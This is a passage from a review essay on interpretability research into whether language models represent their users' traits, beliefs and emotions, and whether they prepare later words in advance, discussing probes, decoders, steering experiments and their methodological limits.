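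Choi and colleagues apply the same restriction to SynthSys. Their decoder gets the states over "How many calories should I be eating per day?" but not those over the note about exercise. They trained decoders for Llama-3.1-8B and 70B and tested them on traits left out of training, on first-person descriptions that hint at a trait, and on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had completed a survey about themselves. On the 8B model, the decoders did better than linear probes trained on the same data. The probes transferred badly to conversations in a different format.

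On PRISM, the 8B decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder's answers matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than those of a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. The 70B model gave the right gender 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% when offered a list of options, while its decoder was right 47% of the time. Even 47% is low for what is usually a choice between two answers, and much of the gap between the decoder and the model's own answers is probably because the larger model avoids stating guesses about people's gender.

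The gap between 61% and 73% is what one would hope to see if the decoder were reading the model's assumptions. Suppose instead that it only tracked the users' actual gender, making mistakes equally often for men and women, and that those mistakes had nothing to do with the model's own. If the model's belief is right with probability $b$, the two would agree with probability

$$0.61\,b + 0.39\,(1-b)$$

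which cannot exceed 0.61. On these assumptions, then, the decoder must share some of the model's mistakes.

But base rates could produce the same two figures. A decoder that always answered "male" would score 61% and 73% if 61% of the users were men and the model took 73% of them for men. *What gives you away* reports a strong male default, which makes this explanation more plausible, but that default was in a probe, and Llama-3.1 leaned female when asked for a story about the user. A useful control would be to compute the same scores for a decoder that ignores its input. The sample is also selective, because it includes only conversations for which the model gave the user the same gender in a mock biography and a mock obituary.

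### Edits that the decoder had never seen

To control the model's behaviour, Choi and colleagues wrote questions and answers that fitted a new value (the user lives in Lebanon, not Switzerland) and adjusted the hidden states in 20 small steps so that the decoder would give those answers. They then put the adjusted states back into the model and looked at its replies. When they used the decoder that covers every layer, its answer switched almost immediately and the model's behaviour changed more gradually. When they used the decoder that reads only one middle layer, its answer soon switched but the model's behaviour changed little.

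Both decoders learned from SynthSys, so training data may not explain the difference. The higher layers may use the original clues in the conversation to restore what the edit at one layer changed, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The team also edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons (single units inside the network's layers) most influenced the country the model entered in a biography box about the user, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened these neurons while the model processed the user's message. In one example, the user wrote that they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. The more the researchers strengthened the France neurons, the more likely the model was to enter "France", and the decoders' answers about the user followed this change fairly closely. The decoders' training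 included no such edits, and the single-layer decoder did as well on this test as the one that reads every layer.

This is probably the best evidence in the study that the decoders read something the model uses, because an edit found by an independent method changed both the reply and the reading. The request also helps to show whose trait it was, since a box about "me" required the model to fill in the user's country and not the assistant's. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that the neurons stand for France in general, in which case strengthening them might make the model more likely to mention France in any blank that takes a country. To rule this out, one would need to test a Korean user who asks about holidays in Paris, and check that the edit changes the country the model gives for the user but not the country under discussion.

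### Whether these results escape the floor

Garg objected that a simple reader of the text could do as well as the probes. This objection applies much more to some of Transluce's datasets than to others.

In SynthSys, a question about calories doesn't indicate how often somebody exercises, so a word counter given only the question would have little evidence of the trait. The decoder could name the trait from the hidden states over those same words, so the model must have carried information forward from the note to the later tokens, which is the kind of storage that a partner model needs. But a word counter that was also given the note would do very well, since the note more or less states the answer. SynthSys is therefore good evidence that the model stores a trait it has read about, but little evidence that it infers one.

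*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model stores about its user by passing the information through a channel in which only 16 of 32,768 concepts can be active for each token. In one example, a note implies that the user is male, and the user asks about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts active over the question include the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though neither name appears in the text. When a woman asks about brain fog, they include "girl", "she" and gender identity. These are two selected examples, but they suggest that the model represented the user's gender over words that don't mention it, in a form that overlaps with its representation of names and pronouns. The decoder's training on questions about users did not include gender or age, but with enough training on text, it did about as well on these traits as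 a decoder without the 16-concept limit.

The first-person descriptions are much more open to the objection that traits can be inferred from the words alone. Language models wrote them to be stereotypical, and word counts could identify South Korea from "kimchi jjigae". The decoder is also a complete language model, so it could recover the words from the hidden states and then guess the trait itself. Because it began as a copy of the model under study, its guesses would tend to match that model's, including the mistakes. A decoder trained on more general data, with nothing specifically about users, read the descriptions almost perfectly but was worse at steering, as one would expect if recovering the words is enough for reading but not for steering.

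PRISM is the hardest case to judge. Its conversations are real and the clues faint, so the word-count floor for a user's actual gender is surely far below the 0.92 of the role-played data. But the relevant floor is how well word counts predict the model's *belief* about the user's gender, and Choi and colleagues compare their decoder with probes and direct questions, not with word counts. That floor might be high if the model relies on crude signs, such as assuming that anyone who asks about cars is a man. The model would still have a user model, though a crude one. A comparison with word counts shows whether the model does something sophisticated with the text, which a user model does not require.

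For that reason, interventions matter more here than further improvements in accuracy. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* builds the intervention into the training, using two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a trained matrix $A$ compresses its last hidden state $h$ into a list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. The second copy gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, and a second matrix $B$ adds $Bv$ to its hidden state. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy answers as the model would have answered after reading the whole conversation. All of the second copy's information about this particular user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

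About 27,000 of the conversations came from real exchanges with chatbots, and another 31,000 were prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The study also shows that planted clues can be misleading. The researchers put sentences that give away a trait in front of ordinary tasks and trained probes on the results, much as earlier work had done. On a measure that averages performance over all the values of a trait, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations, evidently because they had learned to detect the planted sentences. Probes trained on the model's own answers about natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations.

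Steering through the 128 numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about a trait, compared with 21% for steering of equal size computed from the full hidden states. Part of the advantage comes from where $B$ places the edit. Replacing $B$ with a random matrix while keeping the 128 numbers made the edit less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs of values tested in Llama and 62 of 86 in Qwen3-8B. The edits also affected free text. Changing the represented income from middle to low shifted travel recommendations towards cheaper options, much like the Hawaii example, and other edits changed a story's protagonist or the choice of film.

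This comes closer than the dashboard study to finding a user model that the network itself relies on. It starts from the model's own answers about conversations, nearly half of them real, and passes the result to a copy that never sees the conversation. But $A$ and $B$ are trained to make multiple-choice answers correct. They might therefore identify a good place to insert an answer to "What is the user's income?" rather than the place where the model represents income when it recommends hotels. The travel example is evidence against this, because nobody asked about income there. A count of how often such edits change ordinary advice, without also changing advice that income shouldn't affect, would be stronger evidence than the 78%.

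## Whether models represent what their partner believes and knows

A user's beliefs, unlike her age, may change with every message in a conversation, including the messages the model writes. Once a child has accepted that whales are mammals, an assistant should stop treating her as someone who thinks they are fish. A model also has to distinguish a user's false beliefs from what its own information implies, even though her messages may be its main source for both.

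Researchers also need false beliefs to test whether a model represents what a person believes. If the belief is true, a probe for it gives the same answers as a probe for the fact, so researchers can't tell from a high score which of the two the probe has detected. For this reason, psychologists have used false beliefs to test children's theory of mind since the 1980s.

### The wrong milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a story in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

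| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Working out what Noor believes requires both the statement and the sentence about what she saw. A classifier that only adds up evidence from single words can get at most three of the four cases right, so the word-count baseline is at most 75% accurate.

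Zhu and colleagues gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. That is only a little above the floor, and the best of about a thousand heads will score well partly by luck.

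The steering results are more informative. The researchers steered the attention heads towards "the character believes this statement and it is false", then asked the models what the character believed.

| Model | Right when the belief is true | Right when it is false | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
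| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions made almost no difference. Steering mainly made DeepSeek answer as if the character had missed something, whether or not she had. The last column hardly changed for DeepSeek but nearly doubled for Mistral. Mistral must already have had information about whether Noor saw the swap and given it too little weight against the facts, since the researchers used the same direction for every story and it can't have supplied that information.

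### How a model keeps belief and fact apart

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the mechanism in three open models with about seven billion parameters each. One example prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers used a form of activation patching that copies only a few dimensions of a hidden state.

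The researchers found two mechanisms. One set of dimensions, which they call the value slot, holds a colour. Overwriting it changes the model's answer about reality almost as reliably as its answer about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't record whether the colour is a belief or a fact. A second set, the router, is active where the question is asked and selects which colour the model gives as its answer. If the researchers copy the router from a question about Anna in one story into a question about the facts in another, the model answers with Anna's belief from the second story, and the first story's colour isn't transferred.

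A model uses the same slot for beliefs it has to infer. When the text says only that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue and missed the repainting, the model looks back to the action she saw. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) had identified this process. In the untuned models, dimensions found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74 to 97% of their usual effect. Changing whom the character saw flipped the inferred belief in 99% of cases.

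Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the value from the context when a question requires it and keeps no dedicated store. Kamdar similarly found that a model retrieved a user's belief from the original passage. A chatbot might therefore keep no standing record of what its user believes, and instead extract the belief from the conversation when it needs it to produce the next words. In these experiments, the phrase "Anna thinks" made the belief necessary. The experiments don't show whether a model would also use a user's belief in an ordinary reply, when the user hasn't asked about it, such as when a child who calls whales fish asks how they breathe.

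The slot also makes probe results harder to interpret. If a probe finds "fish" in the hidden states after the child's message, it may have found a value that the model hasn't marked as her belief.

### Whether the answers hang together

Earlier researchers argued over question-and-answer versions of such stories. Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from language training. Ullman then found that performance collapsed after small changes that would not affect a person's answer, and Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from stress tests. Steele and colleagues give a clear example of a shortcut. They asked a three-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but 28%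 when the text mentioned two, below the 50% expected from guessing between them. Larger models do well even with such controls, and GPT-4o made no errors on a task about which of two painters a character had seen. The more interesting dispute now is whether a model's answers to different questions about the same mind are consistent with each other.

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, start from the definition of theory of mind in cognitive science. It is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Somebody who has one can run it forwards, to predict what a person will do given her beliefs and desires, or backwards, to infer her beliefs and desires from what she does. Both kinds of answer come from one model, so they should agree by Bayes' rule:

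$$P(d \mid b, s, a) \propto P(a \mid b, d, s)\, P(d)$$

Here $d$ is what the person wants, $b$ what she believes, $s$ the actual situation and $a$ her action. A model is *coherent* if its answers for the two sides of this formula agree, even if a human would answer differently. For example, a model is coherent if it predicts that people walk towards food they hate and infers that they hate the food they walk towards.

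In the test scenario, ContainerWorld, a man called John stands beside a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and John has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong. Suppose he thinks the box holds apples and the basket oranges, and a model gives these invented probabilities that he walks to the basket: 0.95 if he likes only oranges, 0.10 if he likes both fruits and 0.05 if he likes only apples. If the three preferences are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, the probability that he likes only oranges should be $0.95 / 1.10 \approx 0.86$. The researchers also ask the model for this probability directly and compare its answer with the calculated value.

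They ran GPT-4o through all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, and found no positive correlation between the mental states it inferred directly and those implied by its own predictions of actions. In a second scenario with the same logical structure, about choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but 0.03 for beliefs. They also used a more lenient measure, which accepted any inferred mental state that would lead GPT-4o to predict the observed action. Agreement on the film task was then 81 to 89%, but with two possible actions many wrong inferences would pass. GPT-4o's answers also showed no consistency between the two scenarios. A later paper, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one.

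The wording of the prompt weakens the film result. The ContainerWorld prompt asks which container John *would* take fruit from, but the film prompt asks which screening Alex *should* go to. If Alex is wrong about the programme, he should go to the film he will enjoy, whatever he believes is showing. A model that answered the question as written would therefore make little use of his beliefs. This might explain the correlation of 0.03 and some of the inconsistency between scenarios, but it doesn't explain the failure in ContainerWorld.

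GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the test reads its answers from the probabilities of single tokens, so the model can't reason in text first. But other results show signs of the same problem. In results listed by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 inferred a character's belief in both versions of the story 97% of the time from what she had seen, but only 40% of the time from her action. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares when a model would say a sentence with what it infers when somebody else says it. The sentences come from Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying things like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Several Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models inferred that the speaker was in situations where the models themselves would not have said the sentence.

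The models may still represent particular beliefs despite this evidence. A network might represent that a child thinks whales are fish and still be bad at predicting how she will act on that belief. Incoherence is a more serious problem for the idea that models *plan* around beliefs, because choosing words to change the child's mind requires predicting what she would conclude from them.

### From characters to the party addressed

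Noor, Anna and John are characters in stories, not people the model is talking to. The narrator reliably states what happened and who saw it, and the question names the person whose belief the model should report. In a conversation, what the user says is evidence about both the world and her beliefs, but her statements may be false. Her beliefs also change as she reads the model's replies. A model could be excellent at the stories and still take a user's false statement as fact.

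Tests that use dialogue don't necessarily close this gap. *DialToM* (2026) gives a model a conversation between two others and has it choose either the mental state of one speaker or a continuation that fits a given mental state. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, uses transcripts of two people searching a building over an audio link, one on site and the other with an incomplete map. Models had to record what each person believed and intended after every utterance, and another model compared these records with ones made by people who had access to video. Across six dialogues with 1,142 utterances in total, OpenAI's o3-mini had slightly more than one discrepancy per utterance. About half were beliefs or goals that the video-based record neither confirmed nor contradicted, and only 18 were plain false beliefs. Some discrepancies were unavoidable, because the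 people with video could see things that nobody mentioned. In both studies, the model observes a conversation it takes no part in.

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell which family of models they are dealing with. Nine models from five families wrote text, and other models had to name the writer's family from a sample. Models seemed to do best with their own family, often with over 90% accuracy, but this accuracy could come from a habit of naming their own family. On maths problems, GPT models identified GPT with an F1 score of 0.37. F1 is $2pr/(p+r)$, where $r$ is the share of GPT texts they labelled "GPT" and $p$ is the share of their "GPT" answers that were right. Two of the nine writers were GPT models, so if all nine contributed equally, a model that always answered "GPT" would have $r = 1$ and $p = 2/9$, giving nearly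 the same F1 score, 0.36.

Accuracy was 33.8% when the writer had probably appeared in the identifying model's training data and 14.9% otherwise. The ability seems to depend heavily on familiarity with a writer's style. It also involves recognizing an author rather than an addressee.

The same study has a better test of whether models take the addressee into account. One model explained a maths problem to another, which then solved it. The prompt either named the solver or called it only "another agent". When the solver was named, explainers gave weaker solvers, such as Mistral-7B, more structured explanations, and those solvers' accuracy improved by up to 10%. Strong solvers hardly benefited. So models can use what they know about a partner's abilities, at least when the prompt tells them who the partner is. But the experiment measured only outputs, and a name might trigger a simpler style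 without the model estimating what the solver understands.

**Speaking as the user.** In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question and then write the user's next message. Another model judged whether that message reacted to the answer. When the models always picked the most probable token, five of eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a genuine reaction on a set of school maths problems, though the largest solved 96.8% of the problems. They typically repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. More random sampling raised the 27-billion-parameter model's rate of genuine reactions from 0 to 22%. Cutting off the end of the answer also produced more reactions, such as requests to finish it.

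Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that some models have "interaction awareness" that doesn't show in their most likely output. The low scores are weak evidence against partner models, because speaking as the user is a different skill from answering her. The high scores are also limited evidence for them, because any user could sensibly respond with "Complete your answer", whatever she believes.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied linear probes to the internal activations of three open models as they played games against others. The probes recovered an opponent's strategy in a repeated two-choice game and an opponent's hidden card in poker, mostly more accurately than the models stated them when asked. These are the model's beliefs about its opponent, and they need not include anything the opponent believes. A third game, The Chameleon, comes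 closer to testing whether a model represents what another player knows. Everyone except one player knows a secret word, and after a round of one-word clues the players vote on who doesn't know it. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in this game too.

The researchers compared the probes only with weak baselines, random guesses and the most common answer. In the repeated game, the opponent has a fixed probability of choosing each option, and her individual past moves were also readable from the hidden states. A linear probe could therefore add up those moves and compute her strategy even if the model does not represent it. This would also explain why steering had a limited effect. Pushing the hidden states towards a different opponent's strategy moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, and one model's choices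 in poker did so no more often than chance. Sobotka and colleagues attribute the limited effect to a gap between what the models believe and what they do, which is also possible.

They also tested whether the decoded beliefs updated correctly during the game. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another 30%. Each time the opponent plays A, the log-odds of the first type should rise by $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$. Early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small, and by the tenth round their correlation with the correct updates had fallen below half its initial value. If the same happened in conversation, a model would be slow to update when a user changed her mind.

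### Separate codes for the two speakers

The clearest internal evidence that models represent their dialogue partner concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they computed four directions in the model's activations, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was to speak.

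The directions for the current speaker were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the directions for the listener were similarly consistent. But the speaker's directions were nearly at right angles to the listener's, so the model can represent one party's anger alongside the other's calm. The pattern held when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant". One would expect this if the model had learned in pretraining to follow both sides of any conversation and reused that ability for chat.

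During a reply, the hidden states contain information about the user's emotion in a form distinct from the assistant's own. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a model represents its partner. However, replies to angry people differ from replies to cheerful ones, so a direction computed over the assistant's turns may partly reflect the wording of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that the "other speaker" directions seem to include how the present speaker might react.

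They also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion that stays active even when she talks about something else. When the speaker discussed a neutral topic without expressing the emotion, a probe trained to find this record chose the correct emotion from 15 options 39% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the probe responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, and the team doubts that it detects such a record. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve the emotion through attention when it is needed, much as the seven-billion-parameter models retrieved Anna's belief.

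For beliefs, the nearest equivalent is Kamdar's probe, which gave no reliable control over behaviour. A better test could use one of the emotion prompts, in which a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Only the dose varies. At 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, the direction for "terrified" becomes more active over his cheerful words and then rises sharply just before the reply. It reflects a danger he hasn't noticed. A representation of his belief would have to encode that he thinks the dose is harmless, even while the model writes a reply warning him that it isn't.

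## Whether models prepare later words in advance

A user's mistaken belief is usually evident in her messages, which a model can refer back to, but it has no such record of the words it hasn't generated yet. If a model that has output "They swim" has already prepared the later word "mammals", some hidden state must carry information that isn't needed to predict the next word, "up". It isn't obvious why training would produce such a state, because training scores predictions one token at a time.

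### How errors on later words change earlier computations

Because attention heads draw on hidden states from earlier positions, a bad prediction may be partly due to what those states contain. Training traces the error back through them and adjusts the parameters that produced them. To separate the effects, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the error on the prediction made at position $j$, ordinary training follows the gradient

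$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at one position to improve a later prediction. An error on "mammals" can therefore change what the network computes at "swim".

This rewards a network for storing useful information early, but not for choosing words that prepare for later ones. The text is fixed in pretraining, so whatever the network predicts after "They swim", the next token it processes is the one in the document. Its predictions therefore don't change the words that follow. The network can still learn something about planning from human text, because people plan their sentences, and predicting their early words may require inferring where the sentence is going.

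Hanna and Ameisen, following a suggestion by Bachmann and Nagarajan, think that training on fixed text may reduce the pressure to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" is still given the "an" from the document when it predicts the next word. They also suspect that planning is hard to learn, because each kind of case needs its own mechanism, and that networks learn it only after simpler ways of reducing the error stop helping. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output should create more pressure to plan, since the model has to continue from any badly chosen word.

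### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for hidden states that help with later words. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, the information most useful for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. For example, at "They swim", a state that represents a sea animal coming to the surface helps to predict "up" and may also help to predict "breathe" a few words later, which would make it a breadcrumb. A state that helps to predict "mammals" later but doesn't help with "up" would be pre-caching, and only pre-caching resembles preparation in the ordinary sense.

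Wu and colleagues trained networks with the $j > i$ terms removed, which they call *myopic* training. A myopic network can still use its earlier hidden states when it predicts a token, but the error on that prediction no longer changes how the network computes those states, so training doesn't encourage it to store information there for later use. The difference in error between a myopic network and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

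They first built a task in which pre-caching should matter a great deal. Position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to repeat the current number, $x_n$, when the switch is off, but must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, while computing one at each position and adding them up later is easy. However, the sine of $x_n$ does not help the network produce its output at position $n$.

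With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, while always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. With $p = 0.01$, more than 90% of the sines are never needed, because none of the next ten switches is on. The ordinary network computed them anyway, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network. Linear probes found the sine of each position's own number after the first layer, and the sines of the earlier numbers only after the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

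Wu and colleagues found a similar result in multiplication when they padded the numbers with zeros. The padding is trivial to predict, so myopic training does not reward any other computation at those positions. On pairs of five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, a small ordinary network got 99% of the products exactly right, while a myopic one got 5%, down from 39% without padding. Longer inputs probably make it harder to attend to the right digits, which would explain the drop, but the ordinary network did better with padding than without it. It had apparently learned to use the padding positions for calculation.

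The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 64-token passages.

| Network | Error per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only to predict the next token, with an ordinary network's past hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic network gained 94% as much from access to earlier tokens as the ordinary one did (1.93 versus 2.05). Pre-caching accounted for the remaining 0.12. It barely hurt next-token prediction, since a network that did not have to prepare for later tokens predicted the next one only 0.02 better (third row). Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

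However, the average may understate how much preparation matters for particular tokens. The gap would also be 0.12 if pre-caching reduced the error by 2 on 6% of tokens and did nothing elsewhere, and a reduction of 2 makes the right token about seven times as probable. A plan to correct a child's mistake would matter for only a few tokens in a reply. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short for a model to benefit from preparing for anything several sentences away.

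In the Pythia models, a family of open language models, the gap in error between the myopic and ordinary versions grew steadily from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. But these networks started from checkpoints that had already received ordinary training. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from that stage, which would make the gap too small, or may not have been trained long enough to adapt to the new regime, which would make it too large. So the trend is suggestive, and the models tested are far smaller than current assistants.

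### Information that spreads because the parameters are shared

There is a third reason a hidden state can contain information that isn't needed to predict the next token. A Transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out that if a computation is useful at some positions, training will strengthen it, and the network will then also perform it at positions where it has no use. They call this *circuit sharing*. For example, a network might represent whales as mammals at "swim" because it learned to classify animals from texts in which the classification helped predict the next word, and now does so wherever animals come up.

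Rofin and colleagues split the training signal for a feature into a direct part (from the prediction at the same position), a pre-cached part (from later predictions that use the feature), and a shared part (from everything else). They then trained an Othello-playing network twice along the same path and added up how far each part moved the network's representation of the board towards its final version. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's contribution.

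| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part made no clear contribution, pre-caching made a small one, and sharing probably made a larger one. So even when the network tracks something it has no immediate use for, it may do so mostly because it learned to track it at other points in the game.

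Pre-caching can still be necessary for some tasks. In one of the paper's toy tasks, a network reads a string of random tokens and then has to output whichever token most often came straight after "A". A two-layer network can do this by first marking every token that follows an "A" and then counting the marked ones. The marks don't help it predict the next token while the string is still random. Networks with myopic training never learned the task, because marking tokens brings no benefit until the network can also count them. A plan for a sentence might likewise depend on an early state that is useless until a later layer can use it.

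### What a prompt reveals about the reply

Most evidence that large models prepare their replies comes from probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of a model's reply from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in pretrained and assistant versions. The last column of the table below lists ways the prompt could reveal each property even if the model had planned nothing.

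| Property | What the model had to do | What the prompt could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Follow an instruction | Some requests call for long answers |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem | Harder problems take more steps |
| Animal | Add a sentence to a story that brings in a new animal | A park suggests a squirrel |
| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | The question may settle the answer |
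| Whether the answer is right | Answer a hard multiple-choice question | Some questions are harder |
| Whether the verdict is right | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Some facts are more obscure |

The probes did better than chance on all six properties. They were less accurate when tested on a different collection of prompts from the one they were trained on, but stayed above chance. Length and number of steps were much easier to predict in the assistant versions than in the pretrained ones, while the other four properties could be predicted in both. Dong and colleagues infer that models learn to plan content in pretraining and structure mostly in assistant training. A simpler explanation is that assistant models give answers of more consistent length to a given kind of question. Within each family of models, the probes predicted length and the animal better in larger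 versions, but larger models did not consistently give better results across families.

Dong and colleagues compared the probes with guessing, but not with a predictor that reads the prompt. This is a serious omission because the models always chose the most probable token, so the prompt determined the whole reply. The probes' success therefore shows preparation only if a property is easier to predict from the hidden states than from the prompt's words. Dong and colleagues argue that the models must have computed something, since some properties become readable only in the middle or late layers. But the last token's hidden state starts with information about that token alone and receives everything else in the prompt through attention, so accuracy would rise over the layers even if the network were only collecting the prompt's words.

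The models had to explain their choice before giving a final answer. A probe that predicts this answer from the prompt may be detecting a conclusion that the model then writes its explanation to reach. But it may only be detecting an answer that the question makes obvious, such as "grocery cart" for where to put grapes before checking out. A model could represent that answer on reading the question without using it to shape the explanation.

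Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before writing them. The pretrained models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most assistants did only slightly better, far below the probes. The estimates did not reflect whatever information about length the hidden states contained. Someone familiar with a model's habits might predict the length of its answer from the prompt more accurately than the model does.

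At successive points in the reply, Dong and colleagues used probes to predict the animal and whether the answer would be right. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that a model begins with an outline, then attends mainly to local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to become clear. Later tokens can still draw on the prompt's hidden states, so the fall would not mean that the model had lost its plan.

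The probes may also have done worst in the middle of the reply because of how the researchers trained them. The training data included hidden states from the end of the prompt and from replies cut off a few tokens before the revealing word. The probes would then have had the most training examples from these two points and the fewest from between them. Training separate probes for each stage of the reply would show whether the information really becomes harder to read.

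### From prediction to preparation

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what the states cause. Hanna and Ameisen, who don't accept decoding alone as evidence of a plan, designed their story test in response. They found that swapping hidden states between prompts seldom swapped the animals. Before running that test, they repeated the probing on six Qwen-3 models and on Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. Guessing among the four most common animals would score about 0.25. The probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama, about the same as in the original study. They scored nearly 0.6 for two of the Qwen models and under 0.5 for the other four.

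They ran the swap on every model except the largest Qwen. It guaranteed that the reply would begin with the other story's first word, but the animal changed at all in less than 30% of cases. The swap affected Llama more than the Qwen models, so the original finding may partly depend on the choice of models.

The two results may be compatible if the animal depends on the story's setting. On this explanation, the probe detected a breadcrumb, a summary of the setting in the prompt's last token that is enough to predict the animal. When the model has to name the animal, it goes back to the story itself, as models seem to do with beliefs.

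Ma and Rui (2026) provide a useful control in *Where's the Plan?*. They had three open models continue passages of ordinary text, then trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict the exact token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell with every step, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a predictor that used only token frequencies. So a hidden state in ordinary prose doesn't routinely contain the words of the next clause in a form that a linear probe can read. It might still contain their topic or tone, which this kind of probe wouldn't detect.

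In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens away on average, far better than they had predicted tokens at that distance in prose. To test whether the line break held more information about that word than a nearby position would, Ma and Rui compared it with the first token after it. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did. Ma and Rui caution that the line break may contain information about the rhyme only because the network attends strongly to the end of the first line. Most of the models they tested made almost no use of that information at the line break.

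### How far ahead the preparation reaches

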